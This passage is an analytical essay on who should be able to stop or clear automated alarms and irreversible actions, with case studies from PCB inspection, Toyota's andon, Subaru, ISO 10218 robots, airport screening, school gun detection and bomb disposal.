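Both models far exceeded the permitted slip rate in the first slice. Some groups of similar alarms appeared only during certain periods, and a random test set contains alarms from the same periods as the training data. A random test therefore couldn't show how the models would perform on later production.

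In its worst slice, the random forest has a slip rate of 15% and reduces alarm volume by about 65%. If 100 of 10,000 alarms are real, it clears 6,435 false alarms and 15 real defects. The operator then reviews the remaining 3,550 alarms, but only 85 of them, or 1 in 42, are real.

The factory will ship fewer defective boards only if her attention improves enough. If she misses 30% of real defects, as Siemens suggests, she lets 30 of every 100 through without the model. With the model, about 40 get through, because the model misses 15 and she misses 30% of the remaining 85. Her miss rate would have to fall below about 18% for the model to reduce the total. A shorter queue might help her do that, but Pfab and Rothering didn't measure operators' performance.

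The model may also copy the operator's errors. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs* trained models to predict the operator's label so that the labeling could be automated. If operators cleared real defects, those pins count as good in both the training data and the slip rate calculation, so the measured slip rate is lower than the true one.

### Auditing what the model cleared

Once the model is running, the factory can measure its slip rate only if people inspect some of the alarms the model was meant to let them skip. Pfab and Rothering suggest random sampling as a simple approach.

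In the example, the model cleared 6,450 alarms, 15 of them real. If an inspector re-examines a random 5% of the cleared alarms, she has a 46% chance of finding none of the 15, in which case the factory would see no sign that the slip rate is fifteen times the limit. In general, a random sample of share *q* contains none of *n* slipped defects with a probability of about (1 − *q*)ⁿ. She would have to re-examine 18% of the cleared alarms, or about 1,170, for a 95% chance of including at least one real one. If she overlooks 30% of the defects she examines, the share rises to 26%. Even then, the model would save nearly half of the original 10,000 reviews.

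At least part of the sample has to be random, because the model can be confidently wrong. It makes sense to sample more after a new product arrives or an engineer changes an inspection range, because the old data may no longer resemble the new boards. The factory also needs to sample boards that raised no alarm, to find defects that the cameras missed.

### Jidoka and the andon cord

A solder printer that keeps missing the same spot has to be stopped. Toyota's production system lets both machines and ordinary workers stop production.

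*Jidoka*, which Toyota translates as automation with a human touch, means that a machine stops itself when it detects an abnormality. The idea comes from the company's origins in weaving. Sakichi Toyoda built looms that stopped when a thread broke, so they didn't keep weaving faulty cloth, and one person could look after many of them. The machine needs a person only after it stops, to find the cause and restart it.

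Workers on an assembly line can also notice faults for which no sensor exists. The *andon* is a signal board that shows which work station has a problem. A worker who notices something wrong pulls a cord or presses a button, which lights up the station on the board and calls a team leader. Usually, the line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of the station. If the team leader has solved the problem by then, a second pull cancels the stop. Otherwise, that section of the line halts.

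This reverses the veto window, because the line stops if nobody responds. The worker can pull the cord without asking permission or proving that the fault is real. But the worker's authority is limited, because the team leader can cancel the stop and normally decides when the line can restart.

If a line finishes one car a minute and 200 people work on the halted section, a three-minute stop loses three cars of output and ten hours of paid labor. Part-finished cars waiting between sections keep a short stop from spreading along the whole line. But if the line keeps running with a fault that repeats on every car, and the next inspection is eight hours away, 480 cars will have the fault. Even if a defective car were no worse than a lost one, stopping would be worthwhile as long as more than 1 stop in 160 prevented a run of 480 defective cars.

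A plant can install the cord without giving workers the authority to stop the line. If supervisors blame workers for lost production, a worker who is unsure about a part has a good reason to let it pass.

### The missing welds in the Subaru Ascent

In July 2018, welding robots at Subaru's Indiana factory missed some spot welds on the new Ascent around the B-pillar, the post between the front and rear doors. Subaru's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2018), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, attributes the missed welds to improper software programming for the robots. Without the welds, the body may be weaker in a crash.

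Subaru's filing listed 293 cars as "potentially involved" and estimated that less than 1% of them, or two or three cars at most, had the defect. Subaru planned to inspect all 293 and to replace and destroy only those with missing welds, because no repair was available. Autoblog (2018) instead reported that all 293 were missing welds and that Subaru would destroy them all. It also reported that nine of the cars had already reached customers.

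Subaru found the first defective car on 21 July, during a routine sampling inspection, and installed corrected software the next day. On 26 July, it decided to issue the recall. The production dates in the filing start on 16 July, so the detection delay was at most about five days.

A sampling inspection therefore caught the fault, but it could easily have missed it. If three of the 293 cars were defective and inspectors examined 1 car in 20, they would have had only a 14% chance of finding any of the three. Subaru didn't report its sampling rate. The inspectors may have been lucky or sampled heavily, or more cars may have had the fault than Subaru estimated.

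Requiring a person to approve every car body would have been a poor remedy. The inspector would have had to notice a few missing welds on about 1 car in 100, and people doing that kind of work stop looking. Fully inspecting the first few bodies after a programming change, a form of staged release, would have caught a weld that the robots always omitted, but probably not one they omitted so rarely.

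The most promising check would have used the robots' operation records, which Subaru already had and used to work out which cars might be affected. If those records show individual welds, a computer could apply jidoka to the robots by comparing the recorded welds with the required ones as each body leaves the station, and holding any body that falls short until a person has looked at it. The list of required welds would have to come from the car's design, because a list derived from the robots' program would leave out any weld that the program wrongly omits.

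### The death at a packing plant in Goseong

A missing weld endangers whoever later drives the car, but a robot's wrong movement can kill the person next to it. On the evening of 7 November 2023, an industrial robot crushed a man in his forties at a plant that packs bell peppers in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check whether this one was working properly. Its arms pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries.

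In the first reports, The Korea Times (2023), citing the Yonhap news agency, said the robot appeared to have malfunctioned and identified the man as a box. The Asia Business Daily's headline, *Robot Mistakes Person for Box*, stated this as fact. The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* added that reported problems with the robot's sensor had delayed a planned test by two days.

By the next day, the police account had changed. The Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* reported that police considered human error more likely than a problem with the machine. Security video showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands. An unnamed officer thought the box had probably triggered the robot, whose sensors identify boxes, and denied that the robot had mistaken a person for a box. CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) carried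 the same statements. Kang Jin-gi, head of investigations at the local police station, said the robot wasn't an advanced AI machine and simply moved boxes onto pallets.

These statements were preliminary. Police had established who the man was, what he was doing and how he died, but the explanation about the box was one officer's interpretation of a video. Investigators were still examining whether the machine had technical defects or safety problems.

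Human error doesn't rule out a design fault. If a box a technician is holding can trigger a robot to move while he is within its reach, the installation gives him no way to block that movement. Neither the Daily Herald nor CBS News mentions a fence or a device he could have used to keep the robot still. Both also report that in March 2023 a robot at a car parts factory in Gunsan seriously injured another worker who was examining it.

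### Stopping and restarting under ISO 10218

The international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose current edition appeared in February 2025. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot itself, and part 2 covers the complete installation, with its tools, workpieces and surrounding equipment. The safeguards in part 2 extend to people who commission, test, maintain or repair a robot, as the man in Goseong was doing. In the EU, both parts became harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer that follows them can presume that it meets the Machinery Directive safety requirements they cover.

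IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the standards committee, describes the main stop functions. Two are mandatory. An emergency stop must end all hazardous machine functions, while a protective stop, triggered by a safeguard such as a light curtain, must end the hazardous functions that the safeguard is meant to control. The new edition adds a normal stop for situations such as the end of a shift, partly to discourage people from using the emergency stop for routine work. The normal stop must halt the robot safely without dropping its load.

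The standard assigns each function a default performance level, a grade from a to e for how reliable the safety control must be. The protective stop, which is automatic, has level d. The emergency stop, a backup button for when the machine has not stopped itself as it should, has only level c. A designer can depart from these defaults after a more comprehensive risk assessment. Demanding more of the automatic stop makes sense because a person may need a second or more to notice the danger and reach the button. In one second, an arm moving at two metres per second travels two metres, and even at 250 millimetres per second, the highest speed that the mandatory reduced-speed function allows, it travels 25 centimetres.

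Under certain conditions, an installation also needs an enabling function. This is commonly a switch that a person must hold in its middle position for the robot to move. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot. The person must therefore keep approving the movement for it to continue, which suits a technician who has to work close to a moving arm.

Both parts also contain requirements for restart interlocks, reset and protection from unexpected start-up. In machine safety, a stop usually remains in force until conditions are safe again and a person resets the safeguard by a separate, deliberate action. The reset must not itself start the machine, so the person has to give another command to start it. For example, closing the gate of a robot cell doesn't restart a robot that stopped when the gate was opened.

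A deliberate restart can still kill someone if the person who gives the command doesn't know that someone is inside the machine. The Iwaki Labour Standards Inspection Office's *労働安全衛生法違反被疑事件を書類送検* (2024) describes a death at a Japanese concrete plant in October 2023. A worker had put part of his body inside a rotating sieve, used to separate gravel from waste water, to clean it while it was switched off. A colleague who hadn't noticed him turned it on. The office referred the company and one of its directors to prosecutors on suspicion of failing to take measures such as locking the starting device and hanging a sign on it, and of failing to arrange a signal before start-up. If the worker had held the only key to such a lock, nobody could have restarted the machine without him.

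## Security screening: who may overrule an alarm

When an explosives alarm stops a cabin bag at an airport checkpoint, somebody has to decide whether the passenger gets it back. Airports differ in who makes that decision and what that person can see.

### Two ways to resolve an alarm

An explosives detection system for cabin baggage draws a red frame around any part of the X-ray image that might contain explosives. Under one procedure, called on-screen alarm resolution, the screener studies the image and decides whether the alarm is true. Many airports give her at most 15 seconds. If she judges the bag harmless, she clears it. Otherwise she sends it to a secondary search, where another officer swabs it for traces of explosives or opens it. Under the other procedure, every bag with an alarm goes to that search, and the screener cannot clear it.

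A person makes the final decision either way, but only the searching officer can get new evidence, for example by taking a laptop out of the bag and testing it. The screener works from the same X-rays as the machine.

Most countries send bags that trigger an alarm straight to a search, according to *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss research centre that works on airport security. Some countries let screeners clear alarms because searches are slow. The machines then in use raised false alarms on 6% to 20% of bags, and CASRA considers it impractical to search 20% of all bags. It cites a computer simulation in which a checkpoint could search 5% of bags without extra staff.

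Three experiments measured the effects of letting professional screeners clear an alarm. Adrian Schwaninger, CASRA's chairman, co-authored all three studies, so they don't independently confirm one another.

### Alarms that screeners learned to ignore

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners on simulated cabin baggage. Some bags contained complete bombs, with a battery, a trigger, a detonator and wires. Others contained only a block of explosive, which often looks like a harmless organic mass on an X-ray. Each group of screeners worked with a different simulated machine.

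| Machine | Explosives that raised an alarm | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that were true | Share of alarms that screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of airports at the time | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| Tuned for fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

The screeners accepted alarms about as often as alarms were true. Somebody who accepted 30% of alarms at random would release 70% of the explosives that the machine had found. The screeners did better than that because they accepted true alarms more often than false ones, but those with the typical machine still ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop acting on true alarms after many false ones.

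Screeners found complete bombs much more easily. Together with the machine, they detected between 79% and 88% of them, even in the group whose machine raised an alarm on only 21% of explosives. They hardly needed the alarm because they could see the wires and the detonator themselves.

Ignoring an alarm can be reasonable. If 30% of alarms are true and the image doesn't help tell which, a screener who clears the bag will be right 70% of the time, although every error lets an explosive through. Hügli and colleagues therefore recommend giving screeners clear instructions on what to do with an alarm whenever fewer than half of the alarms are true.

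Explosives are rarer at a real checkpoint than in the experiment, whose figures imply that about 1 image in 11 contained one. CASRA puts the share at airports at 1% to 2%, and nearly all of that comes from test images and simulated explosives that the authorities use to check the screeners. At that rate, only 4% to 8% of the typical machine's alarms would be true, even if every test counted as a real bomb.

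### Bombs built into electronic devices

Airports have a commercial reason to let passengers leave laptops in their bags, because the queue moves faster, but this clutters the X-ray image and makes the screener's task harder. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) tested this in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* with 100 screeners from one international airport and analysed the results of 98.

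Each screener judged 384 images. Sixteen showed a bomb built into a laptop or another appliance, such as a kettle or a conference phone, and 32 more showed guns and knives hidden the same way. The simulated machine raised an alarm on 12 of the 16 bombs, a hit rate of 75%, and gave 34 false alarms, a rate of about 9%, so only about a quarter of its alarms were correct. Two groups had the machine's alarms, one seeing the devices in separate trays and the other seeing them inside packed bags. A third group saw the devices in separate trays without the machine.

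With the devices in trays, screeners ignored 42% of the true alarms, and they missed 60% of the bombs the machine had missed. With the devices inside bags, they ignored 54% and missed 82%. They were much better at recognising false alarms, clearing 87% of them in the first case and 92% in the second.

The combined result for devices inside bags follows from these figures. Out of 100 bombs, the machine raises an alarm on 75, and screeners accept 46% of those alarms, which makes 34.5 bombs. They also find 18% of the 25 bombs without an alarm, which adds 4.5:

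0.75 × 0.46 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.39.

Screener and machine together stop 39% of the bombs, although the machine alone raises an alarm on 75%. If every alarmed bag were searched, and screeners still found 18% of the bombs the machine missed, the total would be 75% + 4.5%, or about 80%. The gap is smaller when the same calculation is done for devices in trays.

| Procedure | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
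|---|---|---|
| The screener may clear alarms | 54% | 39% |
| Officers search every alarmed bag and no others | 75% | 75% |
| Officers search every alarmed bag, and any other that the screener picks out | 85% | 80% |

The table assumes that a search finds every bomb, which real searches won't. Less effective searches would lower all the figures in proportion, because bags that the screener considers suspicious are searched too. If searches found only 80% of bombs, the right-hand column would read 31%, 60% and 64%. Searching every bag that sets off an alarm would lose its advantage over letting the screener decide only if the extra work made the officers so hasty that their success rate fell by more than half.

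With the devices in trays, screeners who had the machine's help found more bombs than those who didn't. But they dismissed many of the bombs it had detected, and the pair did worse than the machine alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in their meta-analysis of experiments in which the AI was better than the people.

In the experiment, X-ray experts placed the alarms by hand, so the machine's misses may not resemble those of a real detector. Each screener saw only four bombs without an alarm, which makes the 82% figure less certain than the one for true alarms. Bombs also appeared in about 4% of the images, far more often than at an airport, and screeners who almost never see one might do worse.

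### The price in extra searches

Letting screeners clear alarms avoids many bag searches. When devices are inside bags, the machine raises a false alarm on about 9 of every 100 harmless bags, and screeners clear 92% of these. Searching every alarmed bag would therefore add about 8.3 searches per 100 harmless bags.

With *b* for the base rate, the number of extra searches for each extra bomb is the number of false alarms that screeners would have cleared, divided by the number of true alarms that they would have ignored:

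(0.09 × 0.92)(1 − *b*) / ((0.75 × 0.54)*b*),

or about 0.2/*b* when bombs are rare. If 1 bag in 10,000 contained a bomb, officers would carry out about 2,000 extra searches to find one more. If 1 in a million did, they would carry out about 200,000, and at three minutes each this would take 10,000 hours. An airline or a government might well pay that to save an aircraft. But nobody knows the true base rate, and at 1 bag in a billion, the same policy would take 10 million hours for each additional bomb. At such rates, the main benefit may be that attackers expect a search and don't try.

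A machine with fewer false alarms reduces the number of extra searches. With a false alarm rate of 5%, searching every alarmed bag adds only 4.6 searches per 100 bags, and the simulation that CASRA cites suggests that a checkpoint can handle this many alarms with its existing staff. In 2020, airports that buy computed tomography scanners and manufacturers that sell them predicted to the researchers that the scanners could soon reach rates below 5%.

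Huegli and colleagues recommend letting passengers leave electronics in their bags if the machine meets the stricter European standard, but they say screeners should send every bag that triggers an alarm for a search. They also recommend that screeners keep looking at all the images, because the machine misses some bombs that a person can see.

### Why screeners did better in 2025

*Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict the earlier result. The analysis covered 99 screeners, who again worked with a machine that raised an alarm on 75% of bombs. Together, the screeners and the machine found between 90% and 93%. To reach 90%, the screeners must have accepted at least 87% of the true alarms and found at least 60% of the bombs that the machine missed, compared with 46% and 18% for devices inside bags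 in 2022.

The bombs were probably easier to see in 2025 than in 2022. In 2022 they were inside electronic devices, where a battery and wires look normal. In 2025 the researchers inserted images of bombs into ordinary bags, and they attribute the high detection rate to components that trained screeners can recognise. The machine's alarms were also more believable in 2025, because 12% of the images contained bombs and 48 of the 80 alarms were true, compared with only 12 of 46 in 2022.

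Neither experiment varied these two conditions separately, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The 2020 experiment gives some support to both explanations. Screeners using the same machine handled complete bombs well and bare explosives badly, which suggests that visibility matters. They also accepted alarms more often when more of the alarms were true. A smaller part of the difference may come from the choice of participants, because the 2025 analysis left out seven screeners with unusually low detection rates.

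Screeners are useful against a bomb whose parts they can see in the image, because they recognise shapes while the machine estimates materials. The image gives them little useful information about a bomb hidden inside a laptop. An attacker can choose where to hide the bomb, so an airport can't count on its parts being visible.

The 2025 experiment also found a new problem with misplaced alarms, where the machine put its red frame on a harmless object while a gun or a knife lay elsewhere in the bag. Screeners in the groups that received such alarms missed more knives, by about 8 percentage points. The effect was weaker and less consistent for guns, which are larger and more uniform in shape. The researchers suggest that the frame may cause screeners to stop searching the rest of the image, but they didn't track eye movements, so they couldn't confirm this.

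Surprisingly, screeners did no better when only half of the false alarms were misplaced than when all of them were. Those who saw only misplaced alarms may have learned that a false frame meant there was a weapon elsewhere in the bag. Real machines produce both kinds of false alarm, so screeners can't rely on that clue.

If officers search every bag that triggers an alarm, even an alarm that frames the wrong part of the bag can help them find a knife. For bombs, the same policy would have gained at most 10 percentage points in this experiment, compared with about 40 for devices inside bags in 2022.

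### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Gun-detection cameras also produce alarms that people resolve from an image, but the reviewers have no bag to hold back while they decide. Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that examines footage from existing security cameras for objects that resemble firearms. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that the company's own staff review alerts above a set threshold before passing them to the school.

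In Baltimore County, Maryland, trained staff in the school district's safety department validate or cancel each alert. They notify the police if they validate it, and nobody takes further action if they cancel it, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

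On 20 October 2025, the system raised an alert about a student outside Kenwood High School. He was waiting with friends after football practice and had a packet of Doritos. The district gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The system issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police department representative review and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
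| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers drew their guns, handcuffed and searched the students, and found no weapon. The reviewers had made the right decision within two minutes, but the principal passed on the alert eleven minutes after that decision.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Banner's *IG says no bias found* reports that fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. Someone doing this on a phone could overlook the separate text announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after the police had already cleared the school grounds.

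The inspector general also disputed the popular account of the error. A company spokesperson had blamed the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image, but the inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip. Responding to complaints that the software picked out students of color, the inspector general found no sign of bias in it. The student's grandfather still believes that race played a part, and asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

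Four students sued the company, the county, the school board and several officials on 17 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the students allege that the alert had a 90% confidence rating and that Omnilert's reviewers had approved it. They also allege that the principal sent a screenshot to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to the police. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

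School officials say the principal didn't know of the cancellation. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, told WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that she overrode it, and he questioned whether she had the authority to do so. On either account, the cancellation applied only inside the software. Police came even though the reviewers who rejected the alert included a police representative. Another recipient of the alert could still summon police by telephone, so the reviewers lacked final authority over whether police were called.

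### Who should be able to reopen an alert

Omnilert responded to the lawsuit by saying that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", according to WMAR-2 News. This rule would have protected the students at Kenwood, but taken literally it is too strict. Reviewers working from a few images will sometimes cancel an alert about a real gun, and a teacher who then sees the gun must be able to call the police.

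A more sensible rule would let someone reopen an alert only on evidence the reviewers didn't have. A teacher who has seen the student's hand has such evidence, but the principal had the image the safety staff had already examined. If the school's police officer had asked what she had seen for herself, or called the safety department before calling the precinct, he would probably have learned of the cancellation.

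The risk of a mistaken police call also grows with the number of people who receive each alert. The district's cameras had produced thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspector general found that fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. Suppose that 5,000 alerts are false, each goes to 15 people, and each recipient wrongly calls the police about 1 in 10,000 of them. Officers would still be sent to a school seven or eight times for no reason. Sending alerts only to the people who can validate or cancel them removes most of that risk.

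The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same thing. The district has told administrators to contact the head of school safety or the head of schools if they have concerns. It also promised to remind its school police officers of the procedure for after-hours alerts. Training alone would be a weak remedy, because the principal's mistake was easy to make on a small screen. A link to the alert's current status, with the cancellation shown across the image, would have been harder to miss.

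Another company, VOLT AI, promises to prevent such cases by having a person confirm each alert. Its founder says in The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools* that only confirmed alerts go to the school or an emergency dispatch centre. But Omnilert's staff had also reviewed the Kenwood image before forwarding it, and the company told CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that the image closely resembled a gun. An extra reviewer helps only if she sees more than the flagged image, such as the view from another camera. And if she can send an alert directly to the dispatch centre, the school's own staff may have no chance to cancel it before the police set out.

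### The gun that raised no alarm in Nashville

In January 2025, nine months before the Kenwood incident, a student brought a hidden gun into Antioch High School in Nashville, and a deadly shooting followed. When Baltimore County politicians called for a review, CBS News reported that Antioch used the same detection system as Kenwood and that the system hadn't detected the gun.

Omnilert designed its software to find visible firearms, so it can't detect a gun in a bag or under a jacket. Better reviewers would have made no difference in Nashville, because they had nothing to review. Lowering the alarm threshold wouldn't have helped either, as long as the gun was out of the cameras' sight. A school that tightened its rules after Kenwood, where people failed to act on a correct cancellation, would be no safer against a case like Nashville.

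Schools that want to find hidden guns need another kind of sensor, which also produces false alarms. Baltimore City, a separate district from Baltimore County, has installed Evolv scanners at the entrances of 27 high schools. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that the scanners process about 14,000 entries each morning and that roughly 30% trigger an alert, nearly always because of a laptop, a can or a drink container. This amounts to about 4,200 alerts a day, or 156 per school. Officials said the scanners had found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one.

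A district official argued that the scanners deter students from bringing weapons. This may be true, but scanners that missed weapons would also produce a low count. The US Federal Trade Commission has alleged that Evolv's scanners failed to detect weapons in schools several times. If staff open every bag that triggers an alert, they at least gain new evidence, as airport officers do. But a guard who has opened thousands of bags and found only laptops has little reason to keep looking carefully, so the cry-wolf effect can weaken the search as well.

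### Separating the power to stop from the power to clear

The power to stop a bag or a person and the power to clear them can belong to different people, as with Toyota's andon cord. The two decisions can also require different evidence.

For cabin bags, the best arrangement lets either the machine or the screener send a bag to be searched, but only the officer who has searched it can release it. In the 2022 figures, this prevents screeners from discarding true alarms but still lets them stop a bag that the machine hasn't flagged. Stopping a bag wrongly causes a delay of a few minutes, so it is reasonable to stop one on weak evidence.

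Mistakes have very different consequences when a stop means armed police. A wrong stop can get a student killed, and a wrong cancellation can leave a gunman inside a school, so neither decision should rest on weak evidence. Copying the airport rule, so that anybody who receives an alert can trigger the full response, would make incidents like Kenwood more likely. Requiring a physical search before anyone could cancel an alert would be even worse, because officers would have to confront a student after every false alarm.

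A school can instead add a step between doing nothing and sending armed officers. The safety staff could check other cameras or phone an adult who can see the student from a safe distance. Anyone who received the alert could ask for this check, but only the safety staff could turn an alert into a police call. Anyone who had seen a gun would call the police directly, regardless of the alert's status. In a real attack, even a minute's delay may lead to deaths, so the staff would have to skip the check when the image clearly shows a gun.

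Clearing an alarm by image is reasonable when people can read the image well. The Kenwood reviewers recognised a harmless object that the software had taken for a gun, just as screeners recognise the wires of an ordinary bomb. But an image is a poor basis for clearing a laptop that may contain a bomb, because the screener can't see the evidence that would change her mind. A checkpoint or school could test people on the cases that are hardest to see before letting them overrule alarms from images.

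## Bomb disposal: human release of an irreversible action

An airport officer who doubts an X-ray image can open the bag. Bomb disposal technicians try to stay away from a suspicious device, so they send a robot to examine it and often to act on it.

### Six steps from search to all-clear

In a remote operation, the team has to find the device, identify it, choose a response, position the robot, fire, and confirm that the danger has passed. The robot often fires a disruptor, which breaks the device apart to stop it from working. Machines can now do part of several of these steps.

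The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) tested robots and drones for bomb disposal in January 2025, according to Army Recognition's *UK Advances Ground Robotic Trials for Threat Detection and Bomb Disposal*. The Ministry of Defence announced the four-day trials in February, in a release that ASDNews reprinted as *New Robots Lead the Way in Bomb Disposal Innovation*. Robots opened and closed doors autonomously, climbed stairs, inspected improvised explosive devices and fired disruptors at them. Drones with AI looked for threats and people. One of the robots that fired was Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, which used a disruptor model already in service.

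The ministry didn't state who authorised the shots. It used "autonomously" only for the doors, and it said the benefits were that robots can perform more tasks remotely and reduce the burden on the operator. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that an operator gave each firing command. The ministry also didn't report who chose the response or who confirmed afterwards that a device was safe.

A person with a firing button may have less control than she appears to. When software has identified the device and aimed the robot, she has final authority over the shot only if she can check the identification and the aim, and has time to refuse.

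A later British trial concentrated on finding and identifying munitions. According to the UK government's *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe* (2026), Dstl and an Army engineer regiment placed dozens of replica mines and other munitions around a base in Essex. Army operators used AI tools to locate and identify them from sensor data sent by small drones. Dstl reported that it could quickly retrain the models to recognise new threats. The government published no detection or false alarm rates, so the trial shows that the method can work but not how often it does. Dstl planned further trials in 2026 to guide the purchase of equipment for soldiers.

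### How distance buys time

An approval step is most worthwhile when errors do great harm and delay does little. Bomb disposal usually meets both conditions. Nobody can take back a shot, and a badly judged one can set off the bomb. A miss can also kill people who return to the street after the team declares it safe.

Homemade devices follow no common design, so a new one may not resemble anything in a model's training data. Retraining the model quickly helps more with the second device of a kind than with the first. A technician can also be wrong about a new device, but she can send the robot back for another look or ask a colleague.

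Distance allows time for this extra work. After the police have emptied a street, an explosion may destroy windows and a robot, but it is much less likely to kill anyone. Another half-hour of study then has few drawbacks beyond a longer road closure.

The calculation changes if the device may go off by itself. Suppose a badly judged shot and an unplanned explosion would do the same damage, and ten more minutes of study would lower the chance of a bad shot from 5% to 2%. Waiting is then better as long as the device has less than about a 3% chance of exploding in that time.

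Even a timer doesn't necessarily justify letting the robot decide. If everybody has left, the team can let the device explode. The decision is harder when people near the device can't leave, such as patients in intensive care, and an operator has too little time to study it. A commander could then approve a shot in advance, limited to one device and a few minutes. The commander would still have made the decision, but without knowing about anything that changed afterwards.

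Extra time helps only if the operator can use it. *Human-Machine Teaming*, an essay from NATO's explosive ordnance disposal centre (EOD COE), predicts that robots, drones and AI analysis will send operators more and more data to assess quickly. It warns that too much trust in the machines leads to complacency and too little makes them less useful. It argues that people should keep the final decision, so that they don't miss rare or worst-case scenarios, and should keep practising manual disposal. The essay presents its author's personal views, not NATO policy, and contains no measurements.

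The essay recommends automated filtering to prevent overload, which could help an operator monitoring one device through six video feeds. But if the filter hides the only image that shows a second device, part of her decision has been automated. She needs a way to see the unfiltered images before she approves a shot.

### What a robot should do when it loses contact

Radio signals can fade inside buildings, and other transmitters can interfere with them. Crowther and Shepel, in *Phase II Testing of UAV/Sensor Systems for Humanitarian Mine Action in Ukraine*, noted possible electromagnetic noise and degraded GPS during a drone trial in May 2024, although neither seemed to affect the tests much. A designer has to choose in advance what the robot will do when it loses contact, without knowing the circumstances.

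The robot should default to not firing. As soon as the link drops, it should disable its firing circuit and cancel any command it hasn't yet carried out. Otherwise, a delayed command could take effect half a minute later, after a technician has walked forward to find out what went wrong. When contact returns, the operator should have to look at a new image and approve the shot again. Similarly, resetting a safeguard on an industrial robot must not itself start the machine.

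A ground robot that loses its signal should normally stop, because driving on could bring it into contact with the device. But it will then be stuck where there is no signal, and it may block the only doorway. The designer could let it reverse along the path it has just driven until the signal returns, provided it isn't touching or holding anything. If it is gripping a device, it should stay still and keep its grip. A drone can't wait indefinitely because its battery runs down, so before take-off the operator should choose a landing place outside the suspected area.

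When a machine stops responding, people are tempted to walk over and look. During a police operation in Los Angeles in 2021, a technician pressed a button to close the door of a container loaded with explosives, but the door didn't move because a logistics officer had switched off the generator that powered it. The officer walked up to the container and restarted the generator, and the door closed. A person had ended up beside the explosives in a remote operation, even though the radio link hadn't failed. If the technician's controls had shown that the power was off, the officer could have restarted the generator before anyone loaded the container.

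### The Los Angeles detonation

What happened next in Los Angeles shows that an irreversible action can be unsafe even when humans approve it. People made every judgment, and they got the most important ones wrong.

On 30 June 2021, Los Angeles police found about 32,000 pounds of commercial fireworks and more than 300 homemade ones at a house on East 27th Street. The bomb squad decided to destroy the homemade fireworks on the spot in a total containment vessel, a truck-mounted steel sphere that can contain an explosion up to a certain size. The vessel burst, and its door, which weighed about 525 pounds, flew about 1,300 feet and hit the roof of a house, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Inquiry Regarding the 27th Street Explosion* (2022).

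The inquiry lists 16 people taken to hospital and 75 who had to leave their homes. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD significantly underestimated weight of fireworks before detonating explosion that injured 17* (2021) puts the number of injured at 17, and a report by Dazio of the Associated Press puts it at 27.

The federal investigation, ATF's *716 E. 27th Street Explosion* (2021), classified the explosion as accidental. Its figures, in pounds of TNT equivalent, show how far off the squad was. The inspector general's inquiry reproduces them.

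| | Squad's figure | Investigators' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Homemade fireworks | about 10 | 28.08 |
| Charge used to set them off | 6.5 | 11.77 |
| Total | about 16.5 | 39.85 |
| Vessel's limit for a single explosion | 40 | 33.28 |

The true total was even higher, because the investigators left out several items whose contents they didn't know.

The technicians had judged the weight of the fireworks by looking at and holding them. One estimated 1.5 ounces of powder in each large device and half an ounce in each small one, and believed he had guessed high. Samples later weighed 4.94 and 1.3 ounces. The squad's limit was also wrong. According to Click2Houston's *Feds* (2021), technicians had no formal training on the vessel and learned to use it on the job.

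If the squad had corrected only the weight or only the limit, the load would still have appeared to be within the limit. The squad would have compared either the wrong weight of 16.5 pounds with the right limit of 33.28, or the right weight of 39.85 pounds with the wrong limit of 40, although such a small margin in the second case would probably have worried somebody.

Some of the correct information was available at the scene. The logistics officer weighed the main part of the charge at the equivalent of 11.5 pounds, 77% more than the estimate for the whole charge, but the supervisor still used the estimate. The logistics officer later gave ATF investigators roughly correct limits for the vessel, but he hadn't known the total weight of the explosives inside it.

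### A warning that nobody tested

One technician, whom the supervisor considered the most senior explosives expert there, objected several times. By his account, he told his colleagues that there was too much material for one detonation, and they answered that they had already done the calculations. Later he lifted a corner of the box and told the supervisor that it was too heavy, and the supervisor told him to relax.

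The supervisor remembered it differently. He told investigators that the technician's concern wasn't specific, and that he asked the technician and a colleague to "hash it out". He then walked away because he thought they would speak more freely without him. When he came back, he said, nobody raised a concern that would have changed the plan.

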